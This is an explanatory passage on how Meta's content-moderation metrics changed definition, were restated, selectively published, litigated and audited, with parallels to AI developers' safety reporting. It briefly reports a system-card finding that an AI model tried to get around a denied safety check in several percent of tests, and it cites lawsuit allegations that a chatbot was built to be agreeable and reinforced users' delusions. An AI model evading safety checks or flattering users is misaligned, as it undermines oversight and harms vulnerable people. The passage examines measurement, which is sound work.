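| Metric definitions | Items that users had also reported stopped counting as proactive (late 2022) | Two quarters calculated both ways |
| | Comments stopped counting as reported just because the post above them was (2023) | No revision listed |
| Restatements | The prevalence of graphic violence in the third quarter of 2020 had been too low | Replaced |

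Three of the 16 entries give the size of a change, and two more refer to tables comparing old and new figures. The others give only its direction, call the effect small, or don't describe its size. Meta includes many of the revised figures in its reports, so a reader who had saved the earlier edition could often work out the difference.

### Counting the same removals differently

Facebook used to count two actions when it removed a post with one photograph, one for the post and one for the photograph. In November 2018, it decided to count such a removal as one action. Plumb (2019), in *Information quality processes for Community Standards Violations metrics*, explained that the logging system had to combine several actions that took place within a few milliseconds, without missing any or counting any twice, and that it made mistakes. Facebook found the fault in July 2019 and disclosed it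 that November. By then, it had published incorrect figures for three quarters, affecting content actioned, proactive rates, appeals and restored posts. The fault did not affect the moderation itself, and Facebook did not correct its prevalence figures.

Facebook published the old and corrected figures for those quarters, but it could not correct for a second fault it disclosed at the same time. One of its systems, which mainly handled posts with links, had not logged a removal if nobody tried to view the post within seven days of its creation. Facebook could not work out how many removals were missing, so it described its spam figures as minimum estimates.

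Comparing records that ought to agree can catch some of these faults. Facebook began checking that appealed posts also appeared in its log of removals, since a post must be removed before anyone can appeal its removal. An AI company could compare appeals with bans in the same way. Plumb also described estimating how wrong a total would be if a whole segment were missing, such as everything human reviewers had removed, and adding checks for the segments that would affect the total most.

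Some counting changes improve a service but make its new figures no longer comparable with earlier ones. In 2024, after feedback from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, Meta started grouping copies of viral images into a single report. If people share the same image 100 times in a day, the center now receives 1 report instead of 100. This helps investigators find urgent cases, but the resulting fall in reports doesn't show that abuse material became rarer. The DSA also affected comparability by requiring platforms to accept appeals for six months. Meta changed its count of fake accounts to match that period, and attributed the increase in removals between the first and second quarters of 2023 to the new accounting.

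### Moving content between categories

When Facebook stopped classing cruel and insensitive content as hate speech in 2020, it recalculated its figures back to the last quarter of 2019. Otherwise, the hate speech total would have dropped even if moderators had treated every post as before.

A move like this can also distort proactive rates. Suppose a platform moves 2 million items from hate speech to bullying, and its software had found half of them before any user reported them.

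| | Found first, before the move | Found first, after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 18 of 20 million (90%) | 17 of 18 million (94%) |
| Bullying | 2 of 5 million (40%) | 3 of 7 million (43%) |
| Both | 20 of 25 million (80%) | 20 of 25 million (80%) |

The rate improves in both categories, although the software finds exactly the same posts. This happens because the posts that moved had a rate of 50 percent, which was below average for hate speech and above average for bullying. Publishing the combined rate would show that nothing had improved.

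Meta removed phishing from its spam category in the third quarter of 2023 to match an earlier change in its policy. Anyone who compares spam totals from before and after that quarter may be counting phishing in only some of them.

A company may also move content to another category and change the rules for that content at the same time. In March 2026, Meta said it would move its enforcement against "violence-inducing conspiracy networks" to its policy on violence and incitement. It also said it would remove QAnon and Antifa content that appeared with signs of a threat. To keep its figures comparable over time, Meta would have to separate posts that had only changed category from posts that it now treated differently.

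### Redefining the proactive rate

Suppose Facebook's software flags a post at nine o'clock, a user reports it at ten, and Facebook removes it at eleven. Before the fourth quarter of 2022, Facebook would have counted this removal as proactive because its software flagged the post first. From that quarter on, it would have counted the removal as a response to a user. For any given set of removals, the stricter definition could only lower the proactive rate or leave it unchanged.

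Meta's descriptions of the effect differ slightly. Rosen (2023), in *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Fourth Quarter 2022*, wrote of "several shifts" in the rates, while in the log Meta called the differences minor and said the change did not materially affect the metrics. Meta also produced a table comparing the two definitions for the third and fourth quarters, which is much more useful than either description.

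The comparison was particularly valuable because the proactive rate for hate speech had just fallen for another reason. According to Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022), Facebook's actions against hate speech dropped from 13.5 million to 10.6 million that quarter because its software had become more accurate, for instance at recognizing joking insults between friends. The proactive rate fell too, since the software removed fewer posts that nobody had complained about. A reader who saw only the published rates could easily have confused the effect of this improvement with that of the new definition a quarter later.

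In the third quarter of 2023, Meta made another change that raised the proactive rate for several types of violation. When a user reported a post, Meta had been treating the comments under it as reported too. If Meta removed a reported post and ten abusive comments below it, the old method would count all 11 items as user-reported, while the new one would count only the post. The proactive rate for these items would rise from 0 to 91 percent.

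This change is defensible because someone who reports a post may not have read its comments. But if reviewers found the comments only because the report led them to the post, the new method overstates how much Meta detected on its own. The log does not include the size of the increase or a comparison of the two methods.

### Revising published figures

In November 2020, Facebook estimated that 0.05 to 0.06 percent of views in the third quarter were of violent and graphic content. Three months later, it revised the figure to about 0.07 percent. Meta kept the original estimate in its log but did not explain the change there. Anyone who compared the next quarter's figure with the original estimate could have mistaken the revision for an increase in violence. To avoid this, readers should take all the figures in a trend from the latest edition of the report. The company should also keep the old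 figures available, as Meta did here, so that people can see how reliable its first estimates tend to be.

Most revisions are smaller. In May 2020, after refining the fixes it had made in 2019, Facebook changed its "content actioned" counts by no more than 3 percent. But three months later, it raised Instagram's count for violent and graphic content in early 2020 from 2.3 million to 2.8 million items, an increase of more than a fifth.

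### Measuring one period under both definitions

When a definition changes, a company can separate the effect of the new definition from other changes by calculating at least one period both ways. Suppose the proactive rate was 90 percent last quarter under the old rule. This quarter, it is 91 percent under the old rule and 93 percent under the new one. The calculation is:

total change = change under the old rule + difference between the rules this quarter

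3 points = (91 − 90) + (93 − 91)

The change in definition therefore accounts for two points of the rise in the rate, and other causes account for one. If the company published only the 90 and the 93, its progress would appear three times as large as it was.

Better still, a company can calculate both quarters under both definitions, as Meta did in 2022, because the change may not affect each quarter equally. If last quarter's rate would have been 91.5 percent under the new rule, the improvement is 1 point by the old rule and 1.5 points by the new one. For the same reason, a company should not add two points to all its past figures. In 2017, when Facebook found only 23.6 percent of the hate speech it removed before users did, a new rule about comments could have had a very different effect.

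For metrics based on samples, such as prevalence, reviewers should apply both definitions to the same items. Suppose that, in a sample of 100,000 views, 50 violate the old rules and 40 of those also violate the new ones. The estimated effect is a drop of 10 violating views, with a margin of error of about 6. If the company had instead applied the old rules to one sample and the new rules to another, and found 50 and 40 violations, the margin of error would be about 19, too large to tell whether the new rules had any effect.

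Before switching to newly trained reviewers, a company can have them relabel part of an old sample to see how many violations the previous reviewers missed. Removal counts are harder to compare, because a company that replaces its detection software will not know what the old software would have removed unless it keeps the old version running for a while without acting on its results.

### Meta's January 2025 rule changes

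On January 7, 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct and focused its own searches on illegal and high-severity violations, relying more on user reports for the rest. Over the next few months, it raised the thresholds for automatic removal, required several layers of review in some cases, and turned off, while it worked on them, automated systems that made too many mistakes.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows the first effects of the changes. Content actioned, proactive rates, appeals and restored posts all fell across a range of policy areas, which Meta attributed partly to the changes. These declines are weak evidence of what users saw. Prevalence was stable for most types of violation, but on Facebook it rose slightly for bullying and harassment, from 0.06–0.07 to 0.07–0.08 percent of views, and somewhat more for violent and graphic content.

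Prevalence counts only views of content that breaks the rules in force at the time. Suppose hateful content made up 0.02 percent of views under the old rules, and the new rules allow the content behind a quarter of those views. Prevalence should then fall to 0.015 percent. If the company still reports 0.02 percent, material that the old rules prohibited has probably risen to about 0.027 percent of views.

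SMEX therefore argued that the new figures could not be compared with earlier ones, which is a strong objection for hateful conduct. SMEX also suggested that prevalence would look lower because Meta's systems were detecting fewer violations. This is less convincing because the prevalence sample includes content that no software flagged, so less detection would leave more violations online and raise the estimate.

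The problem came up again in June 2026, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported a rise in threats and abuse against US lawmakers after the changes. According to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025." Both statements could be true, because the group studied abuse of a small number of people, which would barely affect an average over all views. Nearly all of 2025 also came after the rule change, so a stable rate that year does not show what happened when the rules changed.

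Meta could have labeled one sample under both sets of rules. This is easier for a company that prepares a change months in advance, and the Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticized Meta for announcing these changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure." The Board was concerned that Meta had published nothing about whether it had assessed the human rights risks, and it asked for such an assessment. Comparing the old and new rules would also have helped with that assessment.

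Later figures became even harder to interpret, as those for violent and graphic content on Facebook illustrate.

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce wrongful removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes to reviewer training and the review process |
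| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months. Meta's explanations include both real increases and better labeling, but it did not publish how much each contributed. Efforts to reduce mistakes also raised prevalence in the second quarter of 2025, and the switch to AI tools for measurement in 2026 could have raised or lowered the last figure.

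In 2026, Meta switched from quarterly to half-yearly reports. Meta said this would align them with the reports it has to publish under the DSA, whose templates give platforms a common format. The new reports still break the data down by quarter, so the series can continue, but some figures now come out later. Meta used to publish first-quarter figures in May, but a report on the first half of the year cannot appear before July.

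### Changing the tests for AI models

AI companies face the same problem when they change what counts as harm. OpenAI estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress using detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe the signs of each problem and how the model should respond. In October 2025, OpenAI warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools would evolve. If it broadened its description of emotional reliance, the share of users counted would rise from 0.15 percent even if nobody behaved differently. If it raised its standards for a good answer, the model would appear to get worse. Likewise, Anthropic's ban totals became harder to compare when it widened its description of the rules it enforced.

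Companies also replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) described a standard set of harmful requests that its models handled almost perfectly, and a harder set that OpenAI had created to measure further progress. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) stated that the standard set no longer gave a useful signal and that OpenAI planned to stop publishing it. Its replacement, Production Benchmarks, used longer conversations representative of real traffic.

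OpenAI handled this transition well by publishing results on both sets in the same system card and including two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, for comparison. Readers could therefore see that lower scores on the new set reflected harder questions. The new set also revealed that gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content. By the time of *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI was using Production Benchmarks for these categories.

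A change in how developers train models can also make a metric obsolete. Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to refuse certain requests outright. With GPT-5, it began training them to help as much as they safely could. If a model answers a question about a dangerous chemical with general safety information, its refusal rate falls, even though the answer may be safe. OpenAI's main tests now measure the share of answers that are safe instead. For GPT-6 Astra, they also cover the model's actions.

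An AI developer that keeps an old model can run it on a new test, whereas Meta cannot redo its 2018 moderation under its current rules. OpenAI regularly retests older models, and its cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra all compare the new models with older ones. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 also compares it with earlier Claude models. These comparisons are more reliable than comparisons of scores from different cards. OpenAI warns that scores from its previous cards are generally not comparable with those for Astra, because its policies, graders and data have changed.

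The Astra card shows how comparing results from different versions of a test can mislead. In the card as first published in September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a denied safety check 5 percent of the time. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI updated the test slightly, and the figure rose to 7.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 4.3 percent on the updated test. Compared with Sol's original score, this would have suggested that the two models behaved almost equally well. OpenAI avoided the problem by running all the models in the comparison on the updated test.

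Even these comparisons may not involve the original model. OpenAI uses recent versions of its older models, so a change from the launch score could reflect an update to the model, the test or both. To separate these effects, a company would have to keep the version it originally tested.

The review *GPT-5.6 The System Card* complains that many of OpenAI's measurements are incompatible with those in past cards, but welcomes the company's greater focus on how models behave in real use. A company can offer both comparable figures and realistic tests by adopting better tests while still running a small, unchanged set of old prompts on every new model. Once every model passes the old set, it no longer measures progress, but it can still show if a new model starts to fail.

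When experts disagree about the best definition, a company can publish results under each definition every time. HealthBench Professional, which tests how well and how safely models help clinicians, can reward long answers, so OpenAI reports scores with and without an adjustment for length. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with the adjustment, but 4.6 points lower without it. GPT-6 Sol's answers were only about half as long, so whether it improved depends on how much a reader values brevity.

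## Deciding which measures to publish

Even if its definitions are stable and its figures are correct, a company can give a false impression by publishing only the figures that make it look safe. For example, in 2021 Facebook published a proactive rate of more than 97 percent for hate speech, while its staff had estimated that it removed about 3 to 5 percent of hate speech on the platform. An audit of the published rate would not have revealed the staff estimate.

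### An internal survey and a published rate

In October 2023, 33 US states sued Meta in a federal court in California over harm to young users. A fuller version of their complaint, made public that November, accused Meta of using its enforcement reports to advertise low rates of violations while leaving out internal surveys in which users described far more encounters with harmful content.

Business Insider (2023) illustrated the accusation with two sets of figures. Meta had said that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views on its platforms were of hate speech. But in an internal survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, 19.3 percent of Instagram users and 17.6 percent of Facebook users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

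These figures are less comparable than they look. The published rate, from *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020), covers only Facebook from July to September 2020, so it can't be compared with the Instagram result. The survey also asked about discrimination, some of which Facebook's rules may allow. The comparison omits the period users were asked to recall, which matters because people will remember more hate speech over a month than over a day.

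Prevalence is estimated from a sample of views, so the calculation uses neither the number of reports nor the number of users. Social Media Today misread the gap as a sign that Meta had made the problem look smaller by dividing a small number of reports by its huge user base.

Arturo Béjar, a former child safety leader at Meta, helped develop a second survey while consulting for Instagram. It asked about the previous seven days, and he described it to a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023. According to the Wall Street Journal, 26 percent of users under 16 recalled a bad experience from seeing hostility toward someone over their race, religion or identity, and 13 percent had received unwanted sexual advances. Meta replied that such surveys were part of its safety work and had led to features such as warnings on hurtful comments.

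A survey can find harm that prevalence misses, such as sexual advances. These often arrive in private messages, which a sample of posts would not include. A friendly message from an adult stranger may also not break any rules, even if it alarms the 14-year-old who receives it.

### From a share of views to a share of people

Facebook's published rate and its survey result can both be true, because one is a share of views and the other a share of people. If each view has the same independent chance p of showing hate speech, the chance that someone sees at least one example in n views is:

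chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 10.5 views in every 10,000, p is 0.00105. A person with 200 views then has about a 19 percent chance of seeing hate speech at least once, which is close to both survey results. The chance rises quickly with the number of views.

| Views per person | Chance of seeing hate speech at least once |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 5,000 | 99.5% |

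The 17.6 percent figure is 168 times the 0.105 percent figure, but this ratio would change if people spent more time on Facebook, even if the posts they saw were no more hateful. It therefore doesn't show that hate speech was 168 times as common as Meta had said.

The last row of the table uses the ADL's assumption that a regular user sees 5,000 pieces of content a week. If that was right and the survey asked about a week, nearly everyone should have seen hate speech at the published rate, yet fewer than one in five said they had.

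Uneven exposure could explain much of this. Facebook chooses posts for each person, so someone who has seen one hateful post is more likely to see another. If 17.6 percent of users saw all of the hate speech, and everyone had 5,000 views a week, those users would see about 30 examples each. Even with 200 views per person, concentrating all of the hate speech among a tenth of users would reduce the share who see any from 19 to about 9 percent.

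People also scroll past posts without reading them, forget what they saw, or don't regard a post as hateful when Facebook's reviewers would, all of which lower the survey result. Other factors can raise it. Users may count posts that the rules allow. If they found twice as many posts hateful as the reviewers did, the chance of seeing at least one hateful post in 200 views would be 34 percent instead of 19. Survey answers can also include abusive comments, which Facebook's prevalence figure left out, at least in 2018. People who have had a bad experience may also be more willing to answer.

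The survey therefore doesn't prove that Facebook's prevalence figure was wrong. The states' better argument is that the figure could mislead readers. Someone told that 0.1 percent of views contain hate speech could easily conclude that few people ever see any, and Meta had survey data suggesting otherwise.

A company can avoid this by sampling users as well as views and publishing the share of people affected. Its own records don't depend on users' memories, but it would still need a survey to find out what distressed people. If it publishes survey results, it should include the exact question, the recall period and the response rate, because survey results are easy to misuse too. For example, a person who noticed one offensive joke counts the same in the 17.6 percent as a person who received daily threats.

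Both shares are still averages. In 2020, the ADL also asked Facebook for the prevalence of hate speech aimed at specific communities and for information about what different groups experienced.

### What the courts have decided

Meta said the states' complaint mischaracterized its work with "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents." It has since lost one trial over its statements about safety and settled another, but neither case produced a ruling on whether its enforcement reports were misleading.

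New Mexico brought its own case in state court. On March 24, 2026, after a trial of about six weeks, a jury found that Meta had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act. The jury counted 75,000 violations and set a penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million (Agraz, 2026, *Meta Ordered to Pay $375 Million in New Mexico Child Safety Case*). The case was about whether Meta hid what it knew about child sexual exploitation and harm to children's mental health, and PBS reports that jurors agreed the company had made false or misleading statements. That finding covers Meta's statements on safety as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether a prevalence figure published on its own is deceptive.

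Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company had repeatedly warned that harmful content gets past its safeguards and "did not deceive anyone," according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that with more than 2 billion users, some will see problematic content, Newsday reported. The jury still found against Meta. Users can't learn from a general warning how much harm gets through, but a company that has measured the amount could tell them.

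A judge then heard a second phase of the case without a jury in May. In August, the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for treatment and prevention programs after finding that the company had helped fuel a mental health crisis among the state's young people (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*, 2026).

The federal case addressed prevalence reporting more directly, though only in passing. Meta asked for summary judgment, which lets a court decide claims without a trial if the important facts are not in dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) rejected the request on June 29. The plaintiffs, by then 29 states, had offered evidence of more than a hundred statements they considered deceptive. In one, from 2021, Mark Zuckerberg described Meta's reporting on the prevalence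 of harmful content as a "model."

Meta argued that this was an opinion, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers replied that the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, and a trial would have to establish whether this was commercial speech. She did not examine the prevalence figures or decide whether Zuckerberg's description was misleading. Neither side had given her a full list of the disputed statements, so she made no finding on any individual statement.

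Meta raised six other defences:

- Statements that its platforms are not addictive could not be false, because social media addiction is not an established diagnosis.
- The people who made the statements did not know them to be false.
- The states had no evidence, such as consumer surveys, that the statements misled anyone.
- The law protects statements made to Congress and other government bodies as part of petitioning them.
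- Many statements, including those on Meta's website, were not made to consumers in the course of trade.
- Dozens of statements were "puffery," promotional talk too vague for anyone to rely on.

The judge rejected all of these defences as grounds for avoiding a trial. Two of them matter for anyone who publishes safety indicators. The first is that statements on a company's website, where enforcement reports appear, fall outside consumer law. Meta could still have argued this at trial, but an expert for the states had testified that consumers are particularly likely to rely on a company's safety claims when its product is too technical for them to assess. The second is puffery, which seems a weaker defence for a statistic than for a slogan, since "10 or 11 views in 10,000" is specific enough to rely on.

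The two sides also disagreed about whether the states had to prove that the statements were false. The states argued that, under the law of at least some states, a statement is unlawful if it tends to mislead. This question is central to selective publication because an accurate prevalence figure could mislead without being false. The judge did not decide it, since she found enough evidence that the statements about addiction were false to send the case to trial.

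Some of that evidence came from Meta's own research. Mosseri told Congress in 2021 that he did not believe research suggested Instagram was addictive. The order cites a 2019 presentation, on a study of teenagers' well-being, that described addiction as "common on IG." Meta had never published these results as a safety indicator, but they could still help the states show what the company knew.

The trial opened in Oakland on August 18. Under the plan described in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026), an advisory jury of eight would hear consumer protection claims from California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, and claims by all 29 states that Meta had illegally collected children's data. The states planned to focus on product design and alleged deception because US law shields platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

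Meta settled on August 26, before the jury reached a verdict. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by equivalent obligations. Meta also agreed to restrict teenagers' use of its apps, but it admitted no wrongdoing. The case therefore left open whether Meta should have published its survey results alongside prevalence.

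The settlement does not solve the selection problem either. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, but Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Béjar, who testified at the trial, said someone independent must measure the harm and that the measure should capture what young people experience.

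### What AI developers know but do not publish

An AI company's publications sometimes show that it has a figure it did not publish. OpenAI estimated that poor answers about suicide had become 65 percent less common, which required some estimate of the starting rate, but it did not publish that rate. Anthropic monitors how common particular harms are and presumably records why it bans each account, but its transparency page mostly gives totals.

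Readers can't tell from the missing figures whether OpenAI's starting rate was embarrassing. OpenAI may have thought the rate too uncertain to publish, or worried that readers would treat every answer below its standards as dangerous. But a company with an embarrassing rate would have the same reasons to publish only the improvement.

OpenAI chose better units than Facebook because it reported signs of distress as a share of both users and messages. A company should report harmful answers the same way. Suppose 2 in 10,000 of a chatbot's answers are harmful, and a regular user gets 50 answers a week. If each answer carried the same independent risk, this person would have a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful answer in a week and a 40 percent chance over a year.

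The independence assumption is even less realistic here than on Facebook, because harmful answers may be concentrated in long conversations with people who are already unwell. In that case, far fewer than 40 percent of users would receive one, but some would receive dozens.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They say the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*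 (2026).

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, told CNBC that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it coaches people to commit suicide. She objects to the general claim of safety, not to a particular statistic. Both sides might still cite OpenAI's estimates of users in distress, the company as proof that it disclosed the problem and the states as proof that it knew how many people were at risk. Unpublished figures could matter more, as Meta's internal research did.

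OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep working with experts to add more. It listed parental controls, break reminders and versions of its models suited to users' ages. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, also reports OpenAI's caveat that no system is perfect. This resembles Meta's argument in New Mexico, but the verdict there does not bind courts in the eight states, and the evidence about ChatGPT will differ.

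A list of safeguards is weak evidence of safety unless the company also reports what they achieve. Meta, like OpenAI, offered break reminders, but the federal court's order cites an internal document suggesting that Meta's tools for limiting time online, such as Take a Break, "served as proof points but weren't effective at reducing behaviors." OpenAI's reminders may work better. The company could test them by withholding them from a random group of adult users for a few weeks and publishing how long that group's sessions lasted compared with other users' sessions.

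### Choosing figures that belong together

Before publishing a safety indicator, a company should list every other measure it has of the same harm, including surveys and estimates made for internal use. If one of them would change a reasonable reader's conclusion, the company should publish that measure too.

| Published figure | What readers may wrongly conclude | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
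| Proactive rate of 97% | The company catches nearly all violations | Share of known violations caught |
| Prevalence of 0.1% of views | Very few people see violations | Share of users who see at least one in a week, and survey results |
| 65% fewer poor answers | Few poor answers remain | The rates before and after |
| A new parental control | Children are now safer | Share of families using it, and its measured effect |

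The company should choose which measures to publish before it sees the quarter's results, or it will be tempted to drop whichever figure got worse. Its priorities will probably also influence its choice. Meta, for example, began to publish enforcement precision in 2025, the year it set out to reduce wrongful removals.

Companies have good reasons to withhold some figures. If a company published the share of attacks that its classifiers miss for each type of weapon, attackers would learn where to concentrate. Figures for very small groups could identify individuals. In these cases, the company could combine categories, wait to publish until it has fixed the weakness, or, as Bommasani and colleagues suggest, list the measure as unavailable and explain why, so that readers at least know it exists.

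A harder objection is that disclosure may discourage companies from measuring harm. Meta's surveys and presentations became evidence against it, and a cautious lawyer could advise an AI company not to ask its users whether a chatbot had hurt them. The company would then have no embarrassing results to withhold, but it would know less about its product. Letting companies keep all such research secret would encourage them to continue it, but the public would see only the flattering findings. It would be better for regulators to require every large provider to run the same user survey, with fixed questions and a fixed recall period, so that no company could avoid bad results by declining to ask.

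## Having the figures checked by outsiders

A company can choose sensible metrics, keep their definitions stable and still publish a wrong number. Outsiders can look for such errors, but an "independent review" can range from reading a description of the method to rerunning the calculation. Facebook's 2021 estimate that hate speech made up 0.05 percent of views, for example, raises four questions.

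| Question | How an outsider can answer it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is a share of views a sensible measure? | Study the method | Staff may not follow the method |
| Did Facebook calculate it as described? | Test the systems and repeat the calculation | The labels that went into the calculation |
| Does it agree with other records? | Compare it with a second source | Both sources may share the same fault |
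| Did reviewers label the views correctly? | Have other people relabel a sample | The rules may allow harmful content |

Facebook asked outsiders to review its methods in 2018 and its calculations for the last quarter of 2021. Neither review covered the content labels that every prevalence and precision figure depends on.

### Expert advice on the metrics

Facebook set up its Data Transparency Advisory Group in 2018. Its seven members were academics from fields such as criminology, law, economics and political science, and two Yale professors, Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler, chaired it. According to Princeton SPIA's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), Facebook paid the members a fixed fee before they began, so the payment could not depend on their conclusions.

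Facebook asked the group whether its public metrics were accurate and meaningful measures of violations and of its response to them. Members received confidential descriptions of how the company sampled and labelled content, received more detailed breakdowns of the counts, and could question the engineers and data scientists who produced the metrics. But according to Facebook, they had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the metrics. The company says it reviewed their report before publication only to check for types of confidential information it had defined in advance.

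The group reported in May 2019 that prevalence, content actioned and the proactive rate were reasonable metrics, comparable to those that governments publish on crime. It also found that Facebook's audits of its reviewers' accuracy were well designed, "if executed as described," in Plumb's summary. This finding covers only the design. If Facebook's plan required two people to label each item, but only one did so in busy weeks, the group would have approved the plan without learning of the shortcut.

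The group's 15 recommendations were arguably more useful than its approval, because some of them asked for figures whose absence later caused disputes.

| What the group asked for | Facebook's reply in 2019 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rates | Hard to define, because reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts | Meta published its first global precision estimates for the third quarter of 2025 |
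| Removals as a share of all violating content | Depended on a new metric; exploring ways to explain the relationship | Leaked estimates of 5 percent or less for hate speech became public in 2021 |
| Anonymized or aggregated data behind the metrics | Exploring ways to share it | Readers still could not repeat the calculations in 2022 |

Facebook had a technical reason for not reporting the share of violating content it removed. It sampled views, which gives a poor estimate of the number of violating posts. Suppose a platform has 1,000 popular posts with 100,000 views each and a million obscure ones with 10 views each. A random sample of 1,100 views would include about 1,000 views of popular posts and 100 of obscure ones. Each sampled view of an obscure post would represent 10,000 posts, so labelling one more of those views as violating would add 10,000 to the estimated number of violating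 posts. Posts that Facebook removed before anyone saw them would not appear in the sample.

The group agreed this approach would not work well. Facebook concluded it would need a separate labelling effort, which it did not consider a priority. But the company could have published a rough estimate in views, which doesn't require counting posts. One of its engineers made such an estimate internally that year.

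Facebook rejected another suggestion, to compare its reviewers' judgements with users' understanding of the rules. It replied that users often didn't know the rules and that it could act on very few of their reports. That is a good reason not to treat users' answers as correct, but a large disagreement would still have been worth publishing, because it would have shown readers that "violating content" did not mean what they thought it meant.

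### EY's examination of Meta's calculations

The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) examined how Meta produced its figures, which the advisory group had not done. EY's opinion, which Meta included in its 2022 report on internal controls, covers the metrics for October to December 2021 and the design of Meta's controls at the end of that period. EY followed the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which required it to obtain "reasonable assurance," meaning high but not absolute confidence. It concluded that Meta's statements about its controls and calculations were fair "in all material respects."

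Meta describes some of the controls in a separate summary. It calculates each metric at least twice, once with its usual system and once with independent scripts, and investigates any difference of more than 0.1 percent. For the 17.4 million pieces of hate speech that Facebook acted on that quarter, that would be about 17,000 items. Repeating the calculation catches programming errors, but it would not catch a removal missing from the log that both calculations use. Meta therefore also checks that its enforcement, measurement and reporting systems agree with one another. Such a check might have caught the logging faults that distorted its figures in 2018 and 2019.

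EY expressly gave no assurance about Meta's rules or about how Meta identified, labelled and acted on violating content. Its examination also excluded Meta's description of its methods, including the statement that at least two people label every sampled view. The advisory group had found Facebook's accuracy checks sound provided staff carried them out as described, and EY's opinion does not establish that they did.

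EY also did not decide whether these were the right metrics. Meta chose the criteria, and EY checked the figures against them. The audited figures included a proactive rate of 95.9 percent for hate speech on Facebook. An auditor can correctly confirm this figure even if Facebook missed most hate speech, so the audit could make readers who misread the rate more confident in their interpretation.

The audited tables also show that Instagram acted on 5.5 million pieces of violent and graphic content that quarter and restored 2.5 million. Some of the restored items may have come from earlier quarters, so this doesn't mean that 45 percent of the removals were wrong. But a ratio that high deserved a closer look, and an opinion on whether Meta counted the items correctly can't explain what went wrong.

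An AI company could hire an auditor to check its ban totals in the same way. The auditor could test whether the company had counted each ban once, included every product and excluded its own test accounts. An auditor of Anthropic's figures could also say how much of the rise to 11.4 million bans came from a change in what the company counted. The audit would not show whether the banned users had done anything wrong.

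### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Meta volunteered for EY's examination, but Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all designated very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit each year. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. A chatbot provider would face the same duty if the European Commission designated its service as a very large online platform or search engine.

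Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the first 19 audit reports, published in 2024. Twelve of the 19 services fully met the basic duty to report on content moderation. For the other seven, the auditors' findings varied widely in seriousness:

- Zalando, an online fashion retailer, had published incorrect figures. When the auditors applied the company's own methods to its internal data, they got different numbers.
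- LinkedIn had no documented list of the steps and systems it used to produce its report. The auditors could not design another way to verify the figures, so they reached no conclusion.
- X had left out the error rates of its automated systems and the grounds for users' complaints. The auditors judged it non-compliant.

Zalando's audit is the clearest success, because the auditors recalculated a published figure and found it wrong. LinkedIn's result matters for AI companies too, because auditors cannot check last year's flag rate, even if it is correct, unless the company can say which databases and scripts produced it.

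The audits also revealed errors that companies had found themselves. Meta said it had miscalculated figures about its moderators in two successive reports, from October 2023 and April 2024, and readers could not have noticed the errors.

Zornetta's main criticism is that auditors relied heavily on the companies' own documents and processes. Neither the law nor the Commission had set detailed benchmarks, so platforms could largely define the standards for their own audits. The reports also covered different periods and used different methods, which makes them hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes a similar weakness in the audits of risk assessments, where auditors checked whether platforms had documented a process and whether the paperwork matched the formal requirements.

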